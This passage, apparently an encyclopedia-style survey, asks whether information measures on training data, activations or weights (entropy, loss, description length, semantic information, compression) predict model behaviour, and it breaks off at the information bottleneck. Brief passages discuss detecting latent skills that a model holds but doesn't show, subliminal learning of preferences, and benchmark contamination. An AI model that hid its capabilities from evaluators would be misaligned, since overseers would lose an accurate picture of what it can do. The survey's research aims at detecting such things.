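# Do information measures on training data, activations or weights track how a model behaves?

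## Information measures and the behaviour they are meant to indicate

An information measure is a number, usually in bits, for how much information something holds. The best-known ones come from information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how many binary digits a message needs. Machine-learning researchers have since applied these measures, and newer ones like them, to a neural network's training data, its activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing an input) and its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). They hope the measures will indicate the model's functional behaviour, meaning its outputs, its task scores, how it handles inputs unlike its training data, and its dispositions, such as stable preferences. Nobody can test a large model for every behaviour, so a measure that could stand in for those tests would be useful.

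### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p). Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit; an outcome with probability 1/1024 has 10. Entropy is average surprisal:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived this formula from three requirements on any measure of uncertainty, but justified it by its uses. The main use is coding. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols has an entropy of 5 bits per symbol, and sending each symbol takes 5 binary digits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the more general result that the best code a receiver can decode without ambiguity has an average length between H and H + 1. Any set of probabilities defines a code, with short codewords for likely outcomes, and any efficient code implies a set of probabilities. This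 is why people in the field treat "predicts well" and "compresses well" as equivalent, which is nearly true for a fixed set of data.

Now take two strings, ABABABAB and AABABBBA, and suppose that the second came from tossing a coin. Each has four As and four Bs. Anyone who estimates probabilities from letter frequencies gets one half for each letter, hence 1 bit per letter and 8 bits for either string. Yet a child could continue the first string, and nobody can continue the second. Counting letters throws away their order. If the probabilities depend on the preceding letter, the alternating string drops to 0 bits per letter after its first, while the coin-tossing source stays at 1. (Eight letters are too few to tell a pattern from luck, so imagine both strings running on for thousands.)

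The number of bits therefore depends on the model used to compute it. Shannon's estimates for English illustrate this. The entropy of the next letter, given the letters before it, never rises as more of those letters are included, and Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50% for structure reaching back about eight letters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used modern language models as the predictor and found the bits per character still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context. Like every figure for "the entropy of English", theirs is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, achieved by a particular predictor with a particular amount of context.

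### Loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the data follow one distribution P and the model predicts with another, Q, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

Cross-entropy is lowest when Q equals P, where it equals the entropy of the data. Cross-entropy loss, which training usually pushes down, is cross-entropy measured on real data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or 2 to the power of the loss if the loss is in bits.

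Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "the next letter differs from this one". On the alternating string, its loss is log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits per letter, and its perplexity is 1.11. On a long coin-toss string, where half the letters repeat, its loss is about 1.74 bits per letter and its perplexity is 3.33. Guessing evenly between the two letters would give a perplexity of 2. Of the 1.74 bits, 1 bit comes from randomness in the source and 0.74 from the model's error. We can separate the two only because we know how the string was generated. For real text, nobody knows the true distribution, and a high loss may come from unpredictable data, a poor model or both.

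### Mutual information

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y once X is known. Let a coin toss decide whether the alternating string starts with A or B. Any letter is then uncertain by 1 bit, its neighbour removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between neighbours is 1 bit. Between neighbouring coin tosses it is 0.

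The data processing inequality states that processing Y cannot increase the information it carries about X: for any function T, I(X; T(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y). If a letter, either A or B, carries one bit about X, swapping A and B preserves that bit, while overwriting every letter with A destroys it. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network computes its activations from the layer before, so a late layer can't carry more mutual information about the correct answer than the raw input did. The layers can still make that information easier to use, which the inequality doesn't account for. Similarly, enciphering a text with a fixed key is a one-to-one renaming, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged even if the result is unreadable.

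### Description length

Entropy belongs to a source of messages, not to any one message. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if both messages are as complicated as you like (two long novels, say). Kolmogorov complexity applies to the single object instead. It is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal computer U print the string x and halt:

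K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

For an alternating string of a million letters, the program "print AB 500,000 times" needs about 19 bits to write the number in binary, plus a small overhead for the rest of the program. For a string of a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains the whole string. Switching programming languages changes K, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. However, no algorithm can compute K for arbitrary strings. A file compressor gives an upper bound, but there is no general way to tell how far that bound is above K.

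Practical versions restrict the search to a chosen set of models. A two-part code first describes a model M and then describes the data with the model's help:

L(x) = min over M of [ L(M) − log₂ P(x | M) ]

Suppose the rule "alternate" takes 30 bits to write down and the rule "toss a fair coin" takes 5, plus one bit for each letter it encodes. A thousand alternating letters then take 30 bits under the first rule and 1,005 under the second. The eight letters of ABABABAB take 30 bits under the first and 13 under the second, so the shortest description treats the string as noise. A regularity shortens the description only when there is enough data for the rule to save more bits than it adds. For neural networks, the difficulty is in measuring L(M), the length of the model's description. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that coding the weights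 means rounding them to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts.

The prequential code ("predictive sequential") avoids writing the weights down at all. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first item with the model's prediction, both parties train on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated model, and so on to the end. The total cost is

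L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(x_i)

where p_{i−1} is the model after training on the first i − 1 items. The receiver finishes with the data and with the trained model too, since both parties made the same updates.

For example, a very simple learner could count which letter has followed which and estimate each probability as (times seen + 1) / (total + 2). On ABABABAB, the first three letters take 1 bit each because the learner has no relevant counts yet. The fourth has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits, and the last has probability 4/5 and takes 0.32. The total is 5.3 bits. AABABBBA takes 9.5 bits, more than the 8 needed for a plain list of letters, because the early counts predict the later letters poorly.

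Deep networks can greatly compress labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their uncompressed size. The network they used classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Their code was a sixth as long as the one they got with a variational code, a kind of two-part code that explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the weights.

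The prequential total covers both data and model, so researchers often subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final model and treat the remainder as the size of what the model learned. On a plot of loss during training, the remainder is the area between the curve and its final level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this estimate for its convenience but warn that it isn't rigorous, because both totals are only upper bounds and the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound itself.

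### What researchers measure, and what for

On a training corpus, the usual measurements are a reference model's loss and the mutual information between symbols. Scheibner and colleagues measured both. Their model needed more bits per character for poetry than for web text or Wikipedia. Mutual information between characters fell steeply within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remained even across thousands. Model builders want these measurements to indicate capability, that is, which corpus will teach a model more and whether what it learns will carry over to other tasks. That inference needs an argument, because poetry's higher bits per character could mean that poems hold more to learn or just that they are harder to predict.

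Measures on activations aim to capture how much information a layer keeps about the input and how much it gives about the output. Mutual information is hard to estimate between objects with thousands of dimensions, so many researchers instead train a probe, a small model that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied two-part and prequential codes to probes, so that the score reflects the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. Researchers hope to conclude from probing that the model has the property available and uses it. Others look for signs of generalisation in activations, on the theory that a layer that discards irrelevant detail about its inputs will handle new ones better. Yang and colleagues cite a counterexample from earlier work, an encoder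 that memorises the answers for its training set but still counts as well compressed by the classical criterion.

Measures on weights are the ones most directly meant to indicate memorisation and generalisation. One is the mutual information between the weights and the training set, though Yang and colleagues note that it can be infinite when the training algorithm is deterministic. They propose the regret of the prequential code, which is the total prequential code length minus the code length of the same training labels under the final model. Among image classifiers trained on the benchmark sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation gap (how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images).

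Donoway and colleagues want to detect latent skills, which a model has but doesn't show. A model with a latent skill can score the same as a model that lacks it, so they try to tell the two apart by the number of bits absorbed during further training. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill. Dispositions are probably the hardest to detect, because most of these measures are averages or totals over a whole dataset, and a preference that appears in one conversation in a million barely changes an average.

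### What it takes to track a behaviour

A measure that tracks a behaviour has to rank cases in the same order as the behaviour does, including cases not used to choose the measure. With dozens of candidate measures and a handful of models, at least one measure will correlate with the test scores by chance.

The behaviour also has to change when somebody intervenes on the thing measured. Bigger models trained on more data tend to have lower loss and higher scores, and a correlation across such models can't show which of these differences causes the higher scores. The measure must also stay the same when the behaviour does. Raw file size fails this test, because converting a network's 16-bit weights to 32-bit format doubles the size of the file without changing the value of any weight.

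The two strings make a small test case, where the behaviour is how well someone can guess the next letter. Letter-frequency entropy is 1 bit for both, so it fails to rank them. It also fails under intervention, because shuffling a long alternating string leaves guesses little better than chance but doesn't change the letter frequencies. Entropy given the preceding letter does better. It ranks the two strings correctly, rises from 0 to nearly 1 bit after the shuffle, and stays the same if we rename A and B as X and Y. It would still miss a pattern that depends only on the letter ten places back. By the same standard, a correlation above 0.9 like the one for regret is good evidence about ranking among networks of that kind, but a correlation alone can't show whether a measure passes the other tests.

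Researchers disagree about which measures, if any, can meet this standard for real models. Some argue that statistical measures miss what matters most about behaviour because they leave out meaning, which Shannon set aside as irrelevant to engineering. Others argue that compression tracks capability, because a model can't keep improving its predictions of text without learning more of what lies behind the text. A third group argues that the information in data depends on the learner. Measures such as epiplexity and excess description length are meant to count only what a learner with limited computing power can extract or has absorbed. A fourth group studies the trained weights and expects their complexity, measured for instance by the local learning coefficient, to show what the network learned.

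## The view that statistical information leaves out meaning

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of information theory. Near the start of his 1948 paper, he wrote that messages usually refer to something, but that their meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer can't know in advance which messages people will send, so the system has to work for all of them. Its design therefore depends only on the set of possible messages and their probabilities.

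*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) reprinted Shannon's 1948 paper with an essay by the mathematician Warren Weaver, who sorted the problems of communication into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is how well the received meaning produces the desired conduct. Shannon's theory addresses level A. A model's functional behaviour is closest to level C, so anybody who predicts behaviour from a number of bits is assuming that a level A measure is informative about level C.

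Weaver imagined a source that can send only two messages, the whole King James Bible or the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, either one conveys 1 bit, whatever it contains.

A similar example works for training data. Suppose someone swaps the words "safe" and "dangerous" throughout a large corpus. Like a cipher, the swap leaves every entropy and mutual information in the corpus unchanged. A model trained on the swapped text will reach the same loss as one trained on the original, at least if each word is a single token and their starting weights are swapped too. But the model trained on the swapped text will describe bleach as safe to drink, while the other will describe it as dangerous. No measure that depends only on the probabilities can distinguish the two models.

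However, the two models in the example are equally good at predicting their own texts, and swapping the words back in the second model's output would make the models identical. Bits might therefore still indicate how much a model has learned, even if they can't indicate what it has learned. Weaver thought that the theory of level A was to a significant degree also a theory of levels B and C. He argued this partly by analogy, imagining a "semantic receiver" that decodes each message a second time to suit its audience, but gave no way to calculate anything about it. The solid part of the argument is that levels B and C can only use symbols that got through at level A, so a limit on the bits also limits the meaning.

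### Same meaning, different numbers of bits

Researchers who compare how well models handle different languages often use parallel corpora, in which every sentence appears in each language. They reason that the meaning is the same, so a difference in loss must come from the language or the model. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested this assumption with paraphrases. They trained small language models on European Parliament proceedings, including one for English, one for German and one for all 21 languages in the corpus. They then scored about 2,000 English news sentences, along with two human translations of each sentence into German and a heavily reworded version of each translation.

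For each sentence, they checked whether the English score fell inside the range of the four German scores. Only if it does can the choice of German version change which language looks easier. They repeated the check for loss per token, bits per character and a score based on how highly the model ranks the correct next token. Depending on the score and the model, the English score fell inside the German range for 47% to 52% of sentences. That is a poor result, because it would fall inside 60% of the time if the five scores were in random order.

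Averaging over the whole test set helps. In the four original sets of German sentences, average loss ran from 6.43 to 6.64, against 6.91 for English, so German looked easier with any of them. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the lowest-loss version of each into one set, the next-lowest into another, and so on. The averages for these sets ran from 5.89 to 7.23, so German looked easier than English with the first set and harder with the last, although the sentences in both had the same meanings. This regrouping is a worst case, since no translator would choose the hardest wording 2,000 times. Still, the original German averages differed by up to 0.21, not much less than the smallest gap between German and English (0.27).

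The comparison between languages is complicated by the use of a separate model for each, but the spread among the German versions doesn't have this problem. There, one model gave different scores to sentences with the same meaning. A little algebra explains why. If each sentence has only one meaning, then

p(sentence) = p(meaning) × p(wording | meaning)

and the surprisal of a sentence is the surprisal of its meaning plus the surprisal of its wording. Suppose that a certain meaning has probability 1/1024, and that people put it one way half the time and another way one time in 32. The first wording costs 10 + 1 = 11 bits and the second costs 10 + 5 = 15. A perfect model of the language would give exactly these figures. Poelman and de Lhoneux used tiny models, but scaling up shouldn't remove the difference, because a model that gave every paraphrase the same probability would predict real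 text worse.

Despite this result, Poelman and de Lhoneux consider it fair to compare two models' loss on the same text if both divide it into the same tokens. They also don't go as far as the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a language model learns only form and never meaning. A score's failure to separate meaning from wording doesn't show whether a model trained to improve that score learns meanings.

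### Counting what a sentence rules out

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) complained that people were drawing conclusions about meaning from statistical information theory, which explicitly excluded it. They proposed measuring a sentence's content by the possibilities it rules out, which don't depend on its wording the way a count of bits can.

They began with a very simple language, which has a fixed list of individuals and a fixed list of yes-or-no properties. A state-description settles every property of every individual, so it describes one complete way things could be. The content of a sentence is, in effect, the set of states it excludes. Let p(s) be the probability that sentence s is true before any evidence comes in. The two measures of the amount of content are then

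cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂ 1/p(s)

Their running example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible states. Keeping only age cuts this to eight. If all eight are equally likely, the measures come out as follows:

| Sentence | States ruled out | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is young or a is old | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| a is young or b is young (or both) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
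| a is young | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b are young | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 2 |
| a, b and c are young | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 |
| a is young and a is old | 8 of 8 | 1 | infinite |

There are two measures, inf and cont, because contents can add up in two senses. Inf values add when the sentences are independent, as "a is young" and "b is young" are, so the inf of the two together is 1 + 1 = 2. Cont values add when the sentences have no excluded state in common. "a is young" (0.5) and "if a is young, so is b" (0.25) meet this condition, so together they have a cont of 0.75. "a is young" and "b is young" don't meet it, because both exclude the states in which a and b are both old.

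The formula for inf is the same as the formula for surprisal, but it uses the probability that the sentence is true instead of the probability that somebody will utter it. "All three are young" and "none of the three is old" exclude the same seven states, so both have 3 bits. The four German paraphrases would also get equal scores, but calculating them would require a list of all the possible states that German can describe, with a probability for each. Nobody has such a list for any natural language, let alone for a training corpus scraped from the web.

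Carnap and Bar-Hillel also assumed an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics. For such a receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" contains no information, though a schoolchild or a model partway through training could learn something from it. They acknowledged that the equation has plenty of information in other good senses of "amount of information".

The last row of the table shows the notorious result that a contradiction has the greatest possible content, because it excludes every state. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, calling a contradiction "too informative to be true". Information in their sense doesn't have to be true, so a false sentence that excludes many states is highly informative.

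Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, blamed the paradox on the idea that information comes before truth, and proposed that only true content should count as information. His measure is based on how far a statement is from describing the actual situation exactly. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), this distance Θ is 0 for a perfectly accurate statement, 1 for a tautology and −1 for a contradiction, and the degree of informativeness is 1 − Θ². Tautologies and contradictions both score 0, so the paradox disappears.

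The truth requirement has an awkward consequence, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a caterer who will serve exactly 200 guests. "There will be 201 guests" is false, so it isn't information in the strong sense, while "there will be between 100 and 200" is. Yet the false statement would be more useful to the caterer. Floridi allows for this by separating informativeness from information. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, reject the requirement, arguing that the concept of information can't help explain human cognition if information has to be true.

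Their argument seems even stronger for trained models. A corpus full of false claims about a drug would contain no strongly semantic information on the subject, but a model trained on it would probably repeat the claims. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, which also counts false statements, is therefore better for predicting behaviour. But it covers only what a sentence means to a reader who understands it, and models can pick up other things. In subliminal learning, for example, a model acquires a preference from data with no visible connection to that preference.

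### Information about a source

The philosopher Fred Dretske based his account of information on the connection between a signal and its source. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire because smoke depends reliably on fire. His 1981 book required the signal to make the fact certain, given what the receiver already knows. This requirement is another reason to conclude that information must be true. Dretske's account also defines information by what the signal is about, whereas mutual information is an average over all the signals and sources.

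The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main difficulty with basing a theory of meaning on such connections. The concept *cat* supposedly means cat because cats cause people to think it. But small dogs sometimes cause people to think it too, so the theory has to explain why it doesn't mean "cat or small dog". Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, answered that the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones. Dogs wouldn't trigger the concept if cats didn't, but cats would trigger it even if dogs never did. Fodor also concluded that information and meaning are different, since the concept carries information about a dog when a dog triggers it but still means cat.

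The same difficulty arises with activations. If an activation is high for photographs of cats and some small dogs, it has mutual information with "cat", with "cat or small dog" and perhaps with "indoor photograph". The number of bits doesn't show which of these, if any, the activation represents for the network. To find out, one has to look at how the network uses it.

### Keeping only the information that matters

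In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) turned this idea into a five-step calculation. They count information as semantic if a system needs it to keep existing.

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, choose a time span, and compute the mutual information between the two at the start.
2. Choose a measure of viability, meaning how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy at the end of the time span, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take.
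3. Scramble all the information by pairing each state of the system with a randomly drawn environment. Run both forward and see how much viability drops.
4. Scramble only some of it. A function φ lumps certain states of the environment together, and the system starts out as if it could tell the lumps apart but not the states within a lump.
5. Among the scrambles that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. Whatever it preserves is the semantic information.

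In symbols, with X for the system and Y for the environment at the start,

semantic information = min over φ of I(X; φ(Y)), subject to viability staying the same

For example, some birds hide food around a forest and remember where it is. Many of them would starve if they were moved to random forests, so their memories have a high value. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to whether they crumble within a year, so any correlations between a rock and its field have almost no value to the rock.

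Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places and has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about which one contains food. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't benefit from knowing which of the middle three places contains the food. Treating those three as one possibility leaves three possibilities in total, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of 1.37 bits. So 1.37 of the agent's 2.32 bits are semantic, and scrambling the other 0.95 doesn't harm the agent.

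The measure doesn't require information to be true, but it can account for error. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled. That information counts as semantic because scrambling it changes the bacterium's viability, but its value is negative. Semantic information also can't exceed the mutual information it comes from, which makes Weaver's point about limits precise.

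### What could replace viability in a trained model

A trained model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Its weights are stored in a file, which stays the same whether the model answers well or badly. On a literal reading of the definition, the model is like the rock, and almost none of the information in its activations is semantic.

One fix is to replace viability with something the model does, such as its accuracy on a task, its loss or how often it refuses a request. Experimenters do something similar when they remove information from activations and check whether the output changes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that when a scientist assigns a system a goal from outside, the resulting information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They concede that the scientist chooses the viability function too, but they defend it because it applies to any physical system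 and because an agent pursuing almost any goal has to continue existing first. A score on an arithmetic test can't be defended in the same way, since the test doesn't apply to most physical systems and most goals don't require doing well on it.

The choice of score also changes the result. Suppose an activation encodes whether a text uses British or American spelling. This information is meaningless if the score is accuracy at arithmetic, but semantic if the score is next-token loss, since it helps the model predict "colour". With loss as the score, any correlation that improves prediction counts as semantic, so the distinction between meaning and statistics mostly disappears.

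Another option is to define meaning by a system's history. Some philosophers of biology hold that a small black spot in a frog's vision means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors survive. By analogy, information in a model would be semantic if training preserved it because it was useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the biological version because it relies on a system's history instead of its present workings. The approach has a further drawback for models, because training often rewards only lower loss, which leads back to the same problem.

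These objections matter more for a theory of meaning than for predicting behaviour. Somebody who wants to know when a model will refuse a request can use the refusal rate as the score and find out which information affects it, without deciding what anything means to the model. One practical difficulty is that a system can hold the same information twice. Scrambling only one copy then has no effect, so an experimenter who tried only that would wrongly dismiss the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that such redundancy can produce several equally good answers in the fifth step. A more basic difficulty is that the calculation requires running the system under many different scrambles and recording its behaviour each time, so it depends on the kind of testing that people hoped information measures would reduce.

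### An entropy measure meant to capture meaning

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, proposed a score that comes from activations alone, which they call Information Emergence. Their idea is that meaning belongs to a sequence of words as a whole and not to the words separately. For each layer of a model, they compute

E = I(whole sequence) − average of I(single token)

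The first term is the mutual information between a layer's input and its output at the last token, after the model has read the entire sequence. For the second term, they feed each token to the model on its own, compute the same quantity and take the average. They estimate both terms by training a small neural network to distinguish matching pairs of activations from mismatched ones, which takes about 300,000 sequences.

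They offer several signs that the score reflects meaning. It rises over the course of a sentence and with model size. The rise with size includes a jump in about the same range where scores on arithmetic problems jump, but this is weak evidence because bigger models differ in so many ways. Shuffling the words of ordinary sentences cut the whole-sequence term in one layer of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, from 17.3 to 11.6, while the single-token term stayed near 10.3. But shuffling destroys grammar and predictability along with meaning. Shuffling a meaningless string of As and Bs also changes the entropy of each letter given the one before it.

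Other results in the same paper count against the score. One experiment used lists of four different countries, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia", drawn from a pool of 25. When Chen and colleagues cut the pool to 15, the scores fell, even though the countries' names meant the same as before. The table below compares the scores they reported for GPT-2 XL with the number of bits needed to specify one of the possible lists.

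| Countries read | Bits to pick a list (pool of 25) | Reported score | Bits to pick a list (pool of 15) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 28.4 | 15.0 | 17.2 |

For the first three countries, the score is close to a count of the possible lists. By the fourth, it is too high to be right, because two layers of a fixed network can't share more information than the input contains, which is 18.2 bits with a pool of 25. At least part of the rise must therefore be estimation error.

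A change in formatting had an even larger effect. An extra space before the fourth country, which GPT-2 encodes as a different token, lowered the score at the end of the list from 29.5 to 5.2. Text by GPT-4 also scored about twice as high as text by people (39.2 against 19.4, using activations from GPT-2 XL). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that language models tend to choose probable words. The explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the score measures predictability.

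Information Emergence therefore fails as a measure of meaning. It changes when the meaning stays the same, and the shuffling test can't show that it responds to meaning. Paraphrases like the German ones would make a better test, because a measure of meaning should give a large set of sentences about the same score as a set of their paraphrases.

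## The view that better compression means greater capability

The belief that compression is a sign of intelligence is older than large language models. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing Wikipedia text, on the theory that learning to compress well leads to intelligence. Language models made the idea easier to test, because training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

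### From predictions to a compressed file

Arithmetic coding can use any model's predictions to compress text. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the part belonging to the actual first letter, divides that part among the possible second letters, and so on. The sender then transmits just enough binary digits to identify the final interval. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters.

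Suppose a model gives A and B equal chances at the start, and then gives probability 3/4 to a change of letter at each step. For the string ABA, the first A keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5, the B narrows it to 0.125–0.5, and the last A narrows it to 0.125–0.406. The binary digits 010 stand for the numbers from 0.25 to 0.375, which all lie inside that last interval, so 3 bits are enough. BBB ends in an interval only 1/32 wide and takes 5 bits. Likely strings end in wide intervals, which need few digits. The code is less than 2 bits longer than the string's total surprisal, however long the string is.

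A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a B to a text lengthens the compressed file by 1 bit and adding an A lengthens it by 3, the compressor implicitly assigns B four times the probability of A. Even an ordinary file compressor can therefore generate text or images, though not good ones.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, as a compressor. It shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for the general-purpose compressor gzip. Although Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text, it shrank patches of photographs to 48.0%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Its weights stayed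 fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns in each image or recording from the few bytes it had just processed. A much smaller model trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images.

These percentages leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so with the weights included, the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia is 140 times as big as the original, and gzip does far better. A prequential code would not need to include the weights, but would take a great deal of computation with a model of this size. People who link compression to capability nearly always leave the weights out, so they are measuring how well a trained model predicts new text.

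### Why predicting text might take more than statistics

The main argument is that learning about the things a text describes helps a model predict the text. Suppose a corpus contains sums such as "4817 + 2396 = 7213". A model that has learned only that digits follow the equals sign needs 3.3 bits for each digit of the answer, or about 13 bits in total. It could memorise some of the sums, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the efficient way to save the 13 bits is to learn to add. Any task with a written answer becomes a prediction task once somebody writes the question in front of the answer.

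There is also a mathematical version, which Delétang and colleagues summarise. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor S averages the predictions of every possible predicting program, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. For any such program q and any text x,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

So S uses at most ℓ(q) more bits than q, even on an endless text. If a short program captures the process that produced the text, S will soon predict about as well as that program, although no computer can run S.

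The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models are far from perfect, and a rare skill or preference barely changes their average loss. If a sum turns up once in a million tokens, learning to add lowers the loss by 13 millionths of a bit per token. A slightly better grasp of punctuation could easily lower it more. A drop in loss therefore means that a model has learned something, but not necessarily how to add.

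The argument also applies only to new text. On its training text, a model can get below 1 bit per coin toss by memorising the tosses, which doesn't help it predict new ones. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, argue that pushing training loss below the entropy of the data makes a model generalise worse. They estimated the entropy of each token and trained small models to bring their loss close to these estimates without going below them. These models generalised better than models trained in the usual way.

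### Bits per character and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared compression with test scores for 31 public models on 12 benchmarks. They measured compression on web pages for knowledge and common sense, on GitHub code for programming, and on mathematical papers for mathematics. They used the newest text available, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it, and gave every model the same amount of context. They counted bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently.

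Average scores rose as average bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would put every model exactly on a straight line). Scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line, no more than a change of prompt can cause. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. This is strong evidence that compression ranks models by capability, at least when the models differ a lot.

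However, the correlation depended on which text the models compressed. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematical papers correlated better with scores than compression of either alone. No single compression measure therefore tracked capability in general, because the text had to resemble the task.

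Three models in Alibaba's Qwen series did better at mathematics than their compression predicted, and a separate test for memorised text suggested that they had been trained on benchmark questions. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation, which is reasonable if benchmark scores stand for general ability. But these models also show that a developer can raise the scores without a matching improvement in compression. The study covered only base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Assistants are no longer trained to predict arbitrary text, so their bits per character mean something different.

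Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the same comparison on newer coding models and at first found no clear correlation. Formatting was part of the problem. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on a Python benchmark, but only 1 after brief training on how to present its answers. Xuyang and colleagues gave all their models this training and tested them on a wider range of tasks and programming languages. Bits per character then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score.

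On a logarithmic curve, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor, so a small saving adds more points for a good model than for a poor one. The models rank in the same order whether the relationship is a curve or a straight line. But the fit was worse for single tasks than for their average, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python. Xuyang and colleagues concede that the fit isn't accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its bits per character. The formatting problem is another limitation, because a model can predict code well and still fail a coding test for reasons that have little to do with code.

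Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) built on the correlation in *Information Capacity*. They rated 56 open models by the bits each model saves per token, divided by the logarithm of the computation it uses. Models of different sizes in the same series got nearly equal ratings, which would let a developer predict a large model's performance from a small one's. But the ratings became nearly equal only after Yuan and colleagues subtracted a constant chosen for this purpose. Still, one constant worked for many series, which is of some interest.

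None of these correlations settles whether two models with equal loss have equal capability.

### Compression inside a network

So far, "compression" has meant shortening a text without losing any of it, but in another version of the view it means discarding some information, much as an MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs doesn't need to keep the colour of the sofa behind the animal. If it discards such details, it might do better on new photographs, because it can't rely on coincidences in the ones it was trained on.

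Naftali Tishby and colleagues had already put this idea into mathematical form in 1999, as the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Y the correct output and Z the network's representation of the input (its activations at some layer). The best representation is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

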